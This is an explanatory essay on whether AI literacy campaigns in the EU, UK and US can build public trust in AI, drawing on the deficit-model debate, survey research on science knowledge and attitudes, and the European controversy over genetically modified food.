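# Why AI literacy campaigns may fail to produce public trust in AI

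## What do AI literacy campaigns assume about the public?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments, schools and technology companies now teach it on a large scale, through courses ranging from a few hours on drafting documents with a chatbot to school lessons on how machines learn from data. Some sponsors want workers with new skills, some want citizens who can protect themselves, and many hope that people who understand AI will feel more comfortable with it and adopt it sooner.

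The hope that teaching people about a technology will win their support is older than AI literacy campaigns. Scientists and officials had this hope for genetically modified food, vaccines and nuclear power. Critics called the view behind it the deficit model, which holds that people resist a technology because they don't know enough about it. Whether this view is right is a somewhat urgent question for AI, because in the United States AI use and worry about AI have risen together.

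### What counts as AI literacy

*What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) defines AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Guidry, who reviewed the most cited literature for higher education, lists it as the first major recent paper on AI literacy. Long and Magerko read 150 documents, including university syllabuses, textbooks and opinion polls, to learn what experts think non-technical learners should know and what misconceptions those learners already hold. They sorted their findings into 17 competencies under five questions.

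| Question | Competencies |
|---|---|
| What is AI? | Recognising AI; understanding what makes something intelligent; knowing that many kinds of technology use AI; telling general from narrow AI |
| What can AI do? | Knowing its strengths and weaknesses; imagining future AI |
| How does AI work? | How computers represent knowledge; how they reach decisions; the steps of machine learning; the part humans play; basic data literacy; how computers learn from data; reading data critically; how AI acts on the physical world; sensors |
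| How should AI be used? | Ethical issues such as privacy, jobs, bias and accountability |
| How do people perceive AI? | Knowing that people program AI |

More than half of the entries on the list concern how AI works, and only one covers ethics. No entry deals directly with the companies that build AI or the regulators who oversee them, although someone deciding whether to trust AI might care more about those companies and regulators than about sensors.

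Long and Magerko note that people trust AI for some tasks and not for others, so accurate knowledge of what it can do should help people decide when to trust it. The goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is, and reaching it will lower some people's trust. Courses with this goal also need constant rewriting. In 2020 Long and Magerko could write that humans were better at most tasks that need creativity or the transfer of knowledge, but a learner who still relied on that statement in 2026 would misjudge AI badly.

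The EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. The definition covers "affected persons" as well as the companies that make and use AI.

Researchers measure AI literacy either by testing what people know (objective literacy) or by asking how much they think they know (subjective literacy). The two can differ widely in the same person, so a finding about "AI literacy" means little unless the reader knows which one the study measured.

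### The campaigns in late 2026

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, obliged providers (those who develop AI systems) and deployers (organisations that use them) to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff. The Act left "sufficient" undefined, as the think tank interface noted in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, and companies did not know what would satisfy it. The European Commission then proposed to drop the duty on companies and instead have itself and the member states encourage literacy. The European Parliament rejected this in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

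The European Union reached a compromise in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers gave two reasons: a strict duty did not suit every kind of company, and it burdened small ones most. The law firm Lewis Silkin concluded in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that the law requires no specific outcome.

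Article 4 covers staff and others who operate AI on a company's behalf, not the public. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records an amendment under which the Commission and member states would have supported AI literacy in the wider population. The final article mentions only helping companies meet their duty. For citizens, the Commission relies on softer measures, promising awareness-raising and "dialogue on AI for all" on its page *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

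Britain's campaign is larger and focuses on work. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026) sets a target of 10 million workers with AI skills by 2030, up from the 7.5 million that the prime minister announced in June 2025. Any adult can take the free online courses, which teach practical skills such as drafting documents and automating administrative work, according to UKTN's *Government rolls out AI training programmes to upskill 10 million workers* (2026). The government runs the programme with 23 large technology companies and wants 2 million of the learners to come from small and medium-sized firms, according to the OECD's *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026). A £200 million fund to help businesses train staff and adopt AI followed in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026).

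In the United States the effort centres on schools. A federal advisory committee recommended a national AI literacy campaign in 2023, and members of both parties introduced a bill on AI literacy soon after. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI education for young Americans. The order created a White House task force and a national AI competition for students. One reason its preamble gives for early exposure to AI is that it demystifies the technology.

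The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, which compares 15-year-olds across countries. The results will give governments an objective measure of what pupils know, but not before 2030 and only for this age group.

Technology companies appear in nearly all of these schemes. Google, IBM and Microsoft promised British workers free training materials for five years when the UK government announced its first target. OpenAI undertook in 2025 to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030, and in the same year it joined Microsoft and Anthropic in paying for a training academy for American teachers. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, who both run organisations that work on public understanding of AI, object to this dependence. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, argue that companies have an interest in showing AI in a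 commercially attractive light and that their courses can turn learners into customers. (They also complain that Britain has no national scheme, which was true when they wrote.)

### What the sponsors hope for

British officials are open about wanting AI adoption. The government lists "facilitating widespread uptake of AI across the economy" among the outcomes it wants from AI Skills Boost. In *AI Skills Boost*, Smith (2026), writing for the agency Skills England, says the problem is that too many people lack digital and AI skills, and calls it essential that people have the right skills and "are confident in using them". When Adobe (2026) joined the scheme in June, it cited the government's ambition of "achieving the fastest AI adoption rate in the G7".

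These sponsors talk about confidence and seldom promise trust outright. Confidence in one's ability to use a tool differs from trust in the tool, but a sponsor who wants people to use it has little reason to separate the two.

Other campaigns have aims other than trust, so it would be unfair to judge them by whether they produce it. Four projects in the English town of Barnsley will share over £800,000 to teach practical AI skills to care workers, builders and women returning to employment, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026). UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, wants people to know how AI affects them and how to protect themselves from undue influence. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia want literacy to strengthen public voice, so that people can challenge a bad system. A course with that aim succeeds when it produces well-founded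 distrust. As an example of public voice, they cite the campaign against the algorithm that graded British school-leavers during the Covid-19 pandemic, which ended in a government U-turn.

### Where the deficit model came from

The idea took its modern form in Britain. In 1985 the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, published *The Public Understanding of Science*, a report by a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer. The report argued that wider understanding of science would help national prosperity, improve public and private decisions and enrich people's lives. It also argued that hostility and indifference to science weakened industry, and that communicating with the public was part of scientists' duty. The Royal Society and two partner bodies then set up a committee to promote public understanding of science, and surveys of what the public knew about science became more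 common.

The name came from opponents. Around 1990, the sociologist Brian Wynne, the physicist John Ziman and others objected that this programme treated the public as a container to fill. They argued that it ignored what people already knew from their own lives, and whether they had good reason to doubt the institutions addressing them.

Hardly anyone claims to follow the deficit model, because the term is one that critics use, so it has to be inferred from what a campaign does. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Training Is Built on a Model That Failed*, infers it from AI literacy programmes in which experts decide what people need to know, package it into workshops and measure success by attendance. Nobody in these programmes asks the participants what they already understand or what worries them. He cites an analysis of 335 studies of AI literacy, most of which focused on technical skills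 and paid little attention to participation.

This is good evidence of one-way teaching but weaker evidence of the deficit model. A first-aid course also delivers expert knowledge in modules, but its purpose isn't to improve public attitudes toward first aid. The deficit model applies only where a sponsor expects the knowledge to change attitudes. Smith's account of a skills shortage that holds back growth comes close to expressing that expectation, and the American order's language about demystifying AI comes closer.

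Illingworth thinks the model survives because it is intuitive. In a 2016 article, Molly Simis and colleagues pointed to the training of scientists, who learn to expect that people will reason from the evidence once they have it, and who rarely study communication. Officials also have a practical reason to favor the model. They can fund a course and count the people who finish it, whereas making a company or a ministry more honest takes longer and produces no such number. The model is also comfortable for scientists, officials and companies because it places the fault with the public.

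The idea is plausible, since people do hold false beliefs about new technologies and experts do tend to be more optimistic than the public. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that 84% of AI experts in the United States expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. For schools, the figures are 61% and 24%. Experts may be more optimistic because they know more, or because people who like AI become AI experts and then depend on it for their income. The gap alone does not show which explanation is right.

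### Three links and an unstated premise

The deficit model sounds like one claim and contains several. For a campaign to build trust in the way the model predicts, three things have to hold:

1. Opponents know less. People who resist AI understand it less well than people who welcome it.
2. Campaigns raise knowledge. People who take part know more afterwards, by a test and not only by their own account.
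3. Raised knowledge raises trust. The learning itself changes attitudes, and the result does not merely reflect the sort of person who signs up.

Each link can hold even if the others do not. Opponents of AI may know less about it simply because they are older or had less schooling, in which case teaching them would not change their opposition. A course may teach people a great deal without making them less wary. Knowledge may also raise trust in some people and lower it in others, which an average would hide.

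The last two links multiply, so a campaign's effect on trust through learning is the knowledge it adds times the change in trust that each unit of knowledge causes. If either factor is zero, so is the effect. If knowledge makes people warier, better teaching lowers trust more. A campaign can still raise trust through other means, such as a friendly presenter or a company's good publicity, but that would be persuasion and would not support the deficit model.

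The current campaigns will provide little evidence on these assumptions. Britain's target is a number of workers trained, and EU law requires companies to take measures but not to achieve results. To test whether knowledge raises trust, researchers have to teach a randomly chosen group and compare its attitudes afterwards with those of people who weren't taught.

The three links rest on a premise that sponsors rarely state, that AI and its makers deserve the trust the campaign seeks. Trust here means the willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of a system or institution that one cannot fully check. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice without calling a doctor trusts the chatbot in this sense. Trustworthiness means the qualities that make trust deserved, namely competence, honesty and regard for the interests of those affected. These qualities belong to the system or institution, so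 teaching the public cannot supply them. Where they are missing, a campaign that raised trust would leave people worse off.

EU lawmakers have at least addressed the premise that AI deserves trust. The first article of the AI Act aims to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and the rest of the law tries to make AI trustworthy through bans, safety requirements and supervision. Whether those rules suffice is disputed, but the literacy duty accompanies them. A training scheme judged mainly by the number of workers trained includes no comparable rules, so it depends on something else to make AI trustworthy.

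### Four outcomes that surveys blur

Even a successful campaign needs a definition of success, and polls about "attitudes to AI" often run four outcomes together.

Trust in a particular AI system is the willingness to rely on what it produces. Long and Magerko observed that this trust varies by task. The same person may accept a chatbot's recipe but reject its diagnosis.

Trust in the makers of AI concerns the companies and the people who run them. A user may find a chatbot accurate and still doubt that its owner will keep conversations private. Polls show that trust varies a good deal by institution, and a general question about AI does not capture these differences.

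Willingness to use AI, or receptivity, can rise while attitudes toward AI worsen. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of American adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Yet Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that use had increased, views had worsened and trust remained low. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* describes a similar split in Britain, where half the population uses AI every week but people worry about privacy and trust. People use things they distrust when an employer expects it, when the alternative is slower or when everyone else does. Still, trust and use are related. In Stanford HAI's comparison of countries, India and Nigeria rank highest both for trust in AI and for deliberate use of it at work, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic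 rank low on both.

Support for regulation is the outcome that officials misread most easily, because it can look like hostility to AI. It may instead reflect low confidence in AI governance, meaning doubt that existing laws, regulators and developers keep AI safe and in the public interest. Many people favour strict rules for aircraft and are still willing to fly. In its 2026 surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asks separately whether the government has done too little or too much to regulate AI and how respondents view AI itself.

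A literacy course could move these four in different directions. Someone who learns how often chatbots invent facts might trust them less, use them more skilfully and want tighter rules. Whether the campaign counts as a failure then depends on which of these a poll asked about.

### How worried people are

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the longest consistent survey series, from the Pew Research Center. In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that level since.

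In a later AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly, and eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. These polls measure concern, which is different from distrust or refusal to use AI. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), although more adults expect AI to harm them than to benefit them.

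Pew's average level of concern about AI has stayed flat, but the age groups have moved in different directions and ended closer together. Among adults aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Among those under 30, it fell slightly to 39% in 2024 and then rose to 55%, the first majority in that group. Young adults are hard to fit into the deficit model. In May 2026, CBS News found that they were somewhat less likely than older adults to expect AI to destroy jobs, and suggested that greater familiarity with AI might be the reason. Six weeks later, Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024. Their share was the same as among people aged 30 to 64 and ten points higher than among those over 65.

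Young people grew more worried about AI despite being familiar with it. Their familiarity may even have added to the worry, though a hard market for first jobs would produce the same pattern. Neither poll measured how much respondents knew about AI, and a person can use a chatbot daily without understanding much about it.

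## Do people who know more science trust new technology more?

Polls about AI rarely test what people know, but surveys about science have done so since the late 1980s. An interviewer reads out statements such as "Lasers work by focusing sound waves", and the respondent answers true or false, then gives an opinion of science or of a particular technology. If opponents know less than supporters, people with higher quiz scores should have more favourable attitudes.

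### A small correlation, almost everywhere

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries, conducted from 1989 to 2004. They used the raw answers instead of published results, which let them treat every survey the same way and avoid the distortion caused by journals preferring striking findings. For each survey, they estimated how strongly knowledge predicted attitude among people of the same age, sex and education. Many surveys asked about several technologies, so there were 499 estimates. Their average was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

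Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other. Since 0.08 × 0.08 is 0.0064, knowledge accounts for about 0.6% of the differences in people's attitudes. (The sum is approximate, because the estimates already allow for age, sex and education.)

The strength of the link depended on the topic. Adding up the coefficients in the model that Allum and colleagues fitted gives these figures for general science knowledge:

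| Attitude toward | Link with knowledge | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 1.8% |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 4.6% |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.1% |

The figures for genetic medicine and nuclear power are too uncertain to distinguish from the one for science in general. The figure for genetically modified food is reliably lower, and the one for environmental science is slightly negative. When the quiz covered biology and genetics instead of general science, the link between knowledge and attitudes to genetically modified food rose from 0.03 to about 0.07, which is still small.

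Defenders of the deficit model can reply that the quizzes are crude, and that a poor measure makes any relationship look weaker than it is. They are partly right, but the relationship still looks weak after correcting for this. One widely used science quiz had a reliability score of 0.62, where 1 would mean no random error. If the attitude questions were equally reliable, the observed correlation of 0.14 between knowledge and attitudes to science in general would rise to about 0.23 (0.14 divided by 0.62), and knowledge would explain about 5% of the variation in those attitudes.

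Suppose a course raised an average person's knowledge of science above that of 84% of the public, and suppose the whole correlation between knowledge and attitudes arose because knowledge improves attitudes. That person's attitude to science in general would rise from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Both assumptions are generous. The gain in knowledge is large, and people who like science probably also read more about it. A survey taken at one moment cannot show how much of the correlation comes from each effect.

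The relationship has at least held up. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries and found a positive link in every country except Morocco. The standardized estimate was 0.158, close to the earlier 0.14. However, the study's measure of knowledge was limited to whether people had heard of a vaccine, counted the study of disease as science, and said they understood a definition of science read to them. It also covered only science in general, where the link had been stronger than for most disputed technologies.

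### How knowledge can divide people

A correlation near zero can mean that knowledge makes no difference to attitudes, or that it goes with support in some people and opposition in others. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study in which the people who knew most about agricultural biotechnology included both its strongest supporters and its strongest opponents.

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) was designed to look for this kind of split. In January 2010, 1,540 American adults answered eight science questions and fourteen problems testing numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, then rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. Under the deficit model, people who understand more should worry more, as climate scientists do. Respondents who scored higher worried slightly less, with a correlation of −0.05 for science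 literacy and −0.09 for numeracy.

Values made a much bigger difference. Kahan and colleagues asked respondents about equality and the role of government. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept social rankings and dislike collective interference, rated the climate risk at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and more collective provision, rated it at 7.4. Concern rose a little with knowledge and numeracy among the egalitarians (0.08) and fell among the individualists (−0.12). In the study's regression, the gap between the two groups was about a fifth wider among high scorers than among low scorers.

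The "polarizing impact" in the title is modest. Knowledge alone explained 1% of the variation in climate concern, and adding values raised this to 30%. Letting the effect of knowledge differ between the two groups added only one more percentage point and was barely statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that the gap between the groups did not shrink as knowledge increased. If people relied on their group's opinion only because they could not follow the science, the gap should have been smallest among those who followed it best.

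The results for nuclear power were different, and in some ways fit the deficit model better. Knowledge and numeracy alone explained 9% of the variation in concern, and concern fell with knowledge in both groups. The gap between the groups widened here too, because concern fell roughly twice as steeply among the individualists. The 9% is much more than the 1.3% for nuclear power in the table above, perhaps because Kahan and colleagues did not adjust the 9% for age, sex and schooling.

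People with more education or scientific knowledge are more polarized on some scientific issues but not on others. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, analysed the 2006 and 2010 General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans. They compared liberals with conservatives, and religious liberals with fundamentalists. The political gap was wider among people with more education or scientific knowledge on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change. The religious gap was also wider among them on the first three. Neither gap was wider among people with more education or knowledge on genetically modified food or nanotechnology, though both subjects were controversial.

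The effects were again small. On stem cell research, the widening of the political gap accounted for 1% to 2% of the variation. The climate result rests on only 141 people. Some questions were also poorly worded, since respondents who knew what scientists say about evolution but did not believe it had no way to say so.

The two groups of topics differed in whether political and religious camps had taken well-known sides. AI is still closer to genetically modified food than to climate change in that respect, since majorities in both parties in the AP-NORC poll worried about how fast AI is moving. The gap between the parties could grow if either made AI a cause.

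Drummond and Fischhoff also measured confidence in the scientific community. People with more confidence were more likely to accept the scientific view on every subject, and the relationship was about as strong for the educated as for the uneducated. On nanotechnology, people with a great deal of confidence in scientists had about 2.6 times the odds of accepting that view as people with hardly any. Knowledge also predicted acceptance on this subject, but the comparison suggests that trust has other sources too.

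### Why might the gap widen?

Kahan and colleagues propose that people reason in ways that protect their standing in their group. An individual's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect relations with friends and colleagues. In their example, an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about global warming would damage those relations, as would an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax, so each has reason to hold the local view. Knowledge and skill with numbers then help a person find evidence for that view and explain away evidence against it. This identity-protective reasoning benefits the individual but harms the public, which fails to agree on facts it needs. Kahan and colleagues offered this account as provisional and in need of experiments.

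The best-known experiment is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by Kahan and three colleagues, which tested 1,111 people. Some participants had to judge from a small table of results whether a skin cream worked, and others whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. Such tables are easy to misread. Suppose 25 people improved with the cream and 7 got worse, while 32 improved without it and 18 got worse. A hasty reader picks the larger number, 32, but the cream helped, because 78% of the people who used it improved, compared with 64% of those who didn't. On guns, conservatives did better when the right answer was that the ban increased crime, and liberals did better when the right answer was that it reduced crime. The gap was widest among the most numerate participants, as the theory predicts.

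Later experiments confirm that numeracy helps people reach the right answer, but mostly don't confirm that it makes them more politically biased. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reviews the follow-up studies and concludes that numeracy improves accuracy but may not affect bias, although one study did find the pattern Kahan had reported. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) tested five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative American sample. People did better when the right answer suited their politics, and those with more numerical skill did better whether or not it did. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports that people read the evidence in a biased way, but its results on whether numeracy makes this worse were inconclusive.

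These failures weaken the leading explanation for the survey pattern, but not the evidence for the pattern itself. Drummond and Fischhoff offer two other explanations. Education may raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge, so that educated people take firmer positions on either side. Or educated people may know better which side their party or church has taken.

Course design depends on which of these explanations is right. If knowledge equips people to defend their side, teaching more science could deepen a dispute. If educated people differ because they follow politics more closely, teaching how a technology works should not deepen it. If the problem is that people are too confident in what they know, a course that shows learners their mistakes might help where a lecture would not.

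Gustafsson and colleagues gave British participants a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism, and people again favoured the answer that fitted their ideology. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly, but in a second experiment, printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. People seem to rely on prior beliefs partly because the evidence is hard to read, and a campaign can make it easier to read.

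### Opponents who think they know

The research so far mostly describes averages across the whole public, where a weak correlation can hide a sharp difference at one end. In 2022 Nicholas Light, Philip Fernbach and colleagues studied knowledge overconfidence, the gap between how much people think they know and how much they know. They covered eight issues with a scientific consensus, including Covid-19 vaccination. According to PsyPost's *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (2022), the strongest opponents of the consensus knew the least and rated their own knowledge among the highest.

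In one study, researchers also had 1,173 American adults bet on their own knowledge, because people can overstate what they know in a survey without penalty. People with stronger opposition were more willing to bet and earned less. Climate change was an exception, which is unsurprising because well-informed people are themselves divided on it.

This supports part of the deficit model. Strong opponents of a scientific consensus often do know less, and critics who dismiss the idea as an insult to the public are wrong about that group. But the model also assumes that people who lack knowledge will accept it when it is offered. Light told Brown University (2022) that people who think they know a lot have little motivation to learn more. For the same reason, he and his coauthors thought the American advertising campaign for Covid-19 vaccines was unlikely to persuade people who already believed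 they knew everything about the subject. In Portland State University's announcement of the study, *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*, Light said that educational interventions "haven't worked very well".

High self-rated knowledge is not by itself a sign of opposition. In the survey of 144 countries, people who said they knew a lot about science were on average more favourable to it, and *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* reports that Americans who thought they knew more were more likely to accept the scientific view on both genetically modified food and global warming. Strong opponents are overconfident because they rate their knowledge highly but score low. It is also unclear whether overconfidence causes opposition. People who think they understand a subject may dismiss experts, but people who have taken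 a firm stand may also feel obliged to claim they understand the subject. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* fits the second explanation, since it links confidence to extreme attitudes in general.

Most people do not become more extreme in their views when they see evidence. In the *Contested science* experiment, 11.9% of participants moved to a more extreme version of their existing view after seeing evidence on climate change, and 8.8% did so on nanotechnology. Participants who were better at judging how well they had interpreted the evidence were less likely to polarize. A course that tests learners early and shows them their mistakes might therefore do more good than one that only explains, though the experiment does not prove this. Overconfident people would still have to enrol, and a voluntary course appeals least to people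 who think they have nothing to learn.

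## What did the dispute over genetically modified food show?

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Until 1996 European officials and companies expected such food to reach the shops without much trouble, because the EU had had approval rules since 1990. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) recounts how a public controversy began when the first cargoes of GM soya and maize then arrived from the United States. The EU authorised no new GM products after April 1998, its environment ministers agreed a de facto moratorium in June 1999, and large food retailers promised to keep GM ingredients out of their own brands. In the United States much of the argument concerned labels. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes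 toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) reports that legislators in 25 states introduced 70 labelling bills in 2016 alone.

In a Pew Research Center poll from the mid-2010s, 88% of scientists and 37% of the American public said GM food was safe to eat, the widest gap on any issue in the poll. *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2016 review by the US National Academy of Sciences that found no convincing evidence of harm to health or the environment. The deficit model should work best in a case like this, where the scientific answer is fairly clear and public opinion is far from it.

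### The strongest opponents knew least

In December 2017 Philip Fernbach and four colleagues surveyed 501 American adults about GM food. (Fernbach also worked on the later study of overconfidence across eight issues.) Respondents rated their opposition to GM food and their concern about it from 1 to 7, and then rated how well they understood it. Next they judged whether 15 statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms", were true or false. Five of the statements were about genetics. A confident answer earned three points if it was right and lost three if it was wrong.

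With each step up the opposition scale, self-rated understanding rose by about a quarter of a point and the quiz score fell by 1.35 points on average. The fall in quiz score amounts to about 8 points out of 45 between the mildest and the strongest opponents. The published test statistics imply a correlation of roughly −0.21 between opposition and knowledge, so the two share about 4% of their variation. That is well above the 0.1% for GM food in the pooled surveys of 40 countries, and the finding held after the team allowed for education, but most of the difference between people remains unexplained.

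The team repeated the study with 1,559 people in the United States, France and Germany. Strong opponents thought they knew more in all three countries, but their quiz scores were clearly lower only in the United States. A larger European survey from 2005 suggests that the French and German results were false negatives, since opponents scored lower in 20 of its 25 countries. Fernbach and colleagues also checked whether people claim to understand GM food merely to justify an opinion they have just given. They asked 537 people about their understanding before asking about their opposition, and got almost the same result.

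The model's claim that opponents know less holds for GM food, at least among the most extreme opponents. But 91% of the American sample reported some opposition, and the average was 4.5 out of 7, so this finding doesn't explain much about why an ordinary shopper is uneasy.

Campaigners objected to the paper. Robinson (2019) said it labelled opponents "ignorant extremists" in *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, a reply on the campaign site GMWatch. That is unfair to the research, which measured what it set out to measure. But two thirds of the quiz had nothing to do with genetics, and none of the sample statements concerned who approves GM crops or who profits from them.

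### Three short lessons

The best evidence for the rest of the model comes from McPhetres and colleagues. They began with surveys. Among 677 Americans, scores on a 14-question quiz about GM food predicted attitudes better than general science knowledge did (partial correlations of 0.27 and 0.15, controlling for age, education, politics, religiosity and other factors). The pattern also appeared in smaller samples from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. A preference for natural food predicted attitudes far more strongly, at −0.57.

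They then ran an experiment with 231 American undergraduates, who took part for course credit and did not know in advance that the subject was GM food. Everyone answered questions in weeks one and five. In the three weeks between, one randomly chosen group watched videos and read material on genes, DNA and how scientists modify them, while the other group learned about nutrition. Each session took about 20 minutes. The researchers left out any claim that GM food was safe or unsafe, because earlier experiments that argued for its safety had polarised people.

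| Average score | GM lessons, week 1 | GM lessons, week 5 | Nutrition lessons, week 1 | Nutrition lessons, week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to GM food | 4.60 | 5.06 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Perceived risk | 3.67 | 3.07 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Correct quiz answers (of 14) | 4.77 | 6.32 | 4.48 | 5.20 |

At the end, the average student in the GM group had a more favourable attitude than about 66% of the nutrition group (a difference of 0.41 standard deviations). Willingness to eat a GM product also rose, from the first lesson onward. Students who were hostile to GM food at first shifted about as much as the others, but the study was not designed to test this, and the researchers checked it only after reviewers suggested it.

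This is a success for the deficit model, and McPhetres and colleagues present it as partial support. Random assignment rules out the objection that only people who already liked science signed up. But only 160 students remained in the main analysis. The last measurement came about a week after the last lesson, so nobody knows whether the change lasted through the term. An implicit test, which measures how readily people link GM or organic food with pleasant words, showed no change.

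The third reason is that the students learned so little. The GM group gained 1.55 correct answers and the nutrition group 0.72, so the GM lessons added less than one correct answer out of 14. If attitudes rose with knowledge at the rate found in the survey of 677 Americans, a gain of that size would shift them by about 0.07 standard deviations. They shifted by about 0.35, roughly five times as much. The comparison is crude, since the quiz may have missed much of what the students learned. But a calm and even-handed presentation may also have reassured the students, apart from anything it taught them. If so, the effect came partly from the manner of teaching, and a campaign that sounded like advertising would lose that part of it.

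### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, called GM Nation?, before deciding whether to allow commercial GM crops. The government promised to consider lay people's views alongside those of its experts. Organisers and volunteers held more than 600 meetings in about six weeks, and the public returned 36,557 feedback forms. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* reports that 54% of the forms opposed ever growing GM crops in the United Kingdom, 2% accepted them in any circumstances, and 8% came from people happy to eat GM food.

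Those figures do not describe the British public, though people still quote them as if they did. *Huxley Summit*, from the science and business society SCI, attributes the 54% to "over half of the population". *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, New Scientist, 2003) reported that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour. Groups such as the Women's Institutes had urged their members to attend. The trade body for GM companies alleged that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, but McCarthy reported at the time that the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this. A House of Commons committee was blunter about the organisers than about the campaigners. Its report, *Conduct of the GM public debate* (TSO), called the exercise "an opportunity missed" because the debate hardly reached anyone without a settled view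 and the official scientific and economic reviews came out too late to inform it.

The pollster MORI found milder views when it interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people at home just after the debate ended. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food and 13% supported it, while the largest group, 39%, did neither. In the same survey, 45% saw possible benefits for consumers, 44% for the environment and 56% for developing countries. Yet 85% thought that scientists and others did not know enough about the long-term effects on health, and 79% wanted regulators who were separate from government.

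The organisers had foreseen self-selection and set up a second exercise to deal with it. According to the Open University, they recruited ten discussion groups, 77 people in all, and excluded anyone who knew much about the controversy or was involved in it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members looked into GM food however they liked, and at the second meeting the organisers asked them the same questions again.

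Members became more worried about every commonly discussed risk and more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health. They also became more willing to accept certain benefits, especially in medicine and for poor countries, and they never came to reject genetic modification outright, as was common at the public meetings. The press simplified these results, as in Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003).

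The results from these 77 people and the 160 students can't be weighed directly against each other, because the two exercises tested different things. The students received three short lessons that other people had chosen for their neutrality. The members of the British groups chose their own reading, in a summer when GM food was in the news, and most of them relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties. No comparison group went without the reading, so some of the change may have come from the news or from the discussion itself. Nobody tested the groups' knowledge either, so a defender of the deficit model can argue that they picked up arguments and not facts. Even if that is true, people outside a laboratory read the way the British groups did, and the sponsor of a course can't control what its graduates read afterwards.

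### What people wanted to know

The fullest account of the reasons for unease comes from PABE, a project that Marris and colleagues ran for the European Commission. Between September 1998 and October 1999 they held 55 discussion groups with 432 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. They chose groups they expected to disagree, including churchgoers, unemployed people, parents of young children, villagers and, in each country, one group with a high level of scientific education. The researchers gave participants little information about GM food, and gave it slowly, to see what people would bring to the subject themselves.

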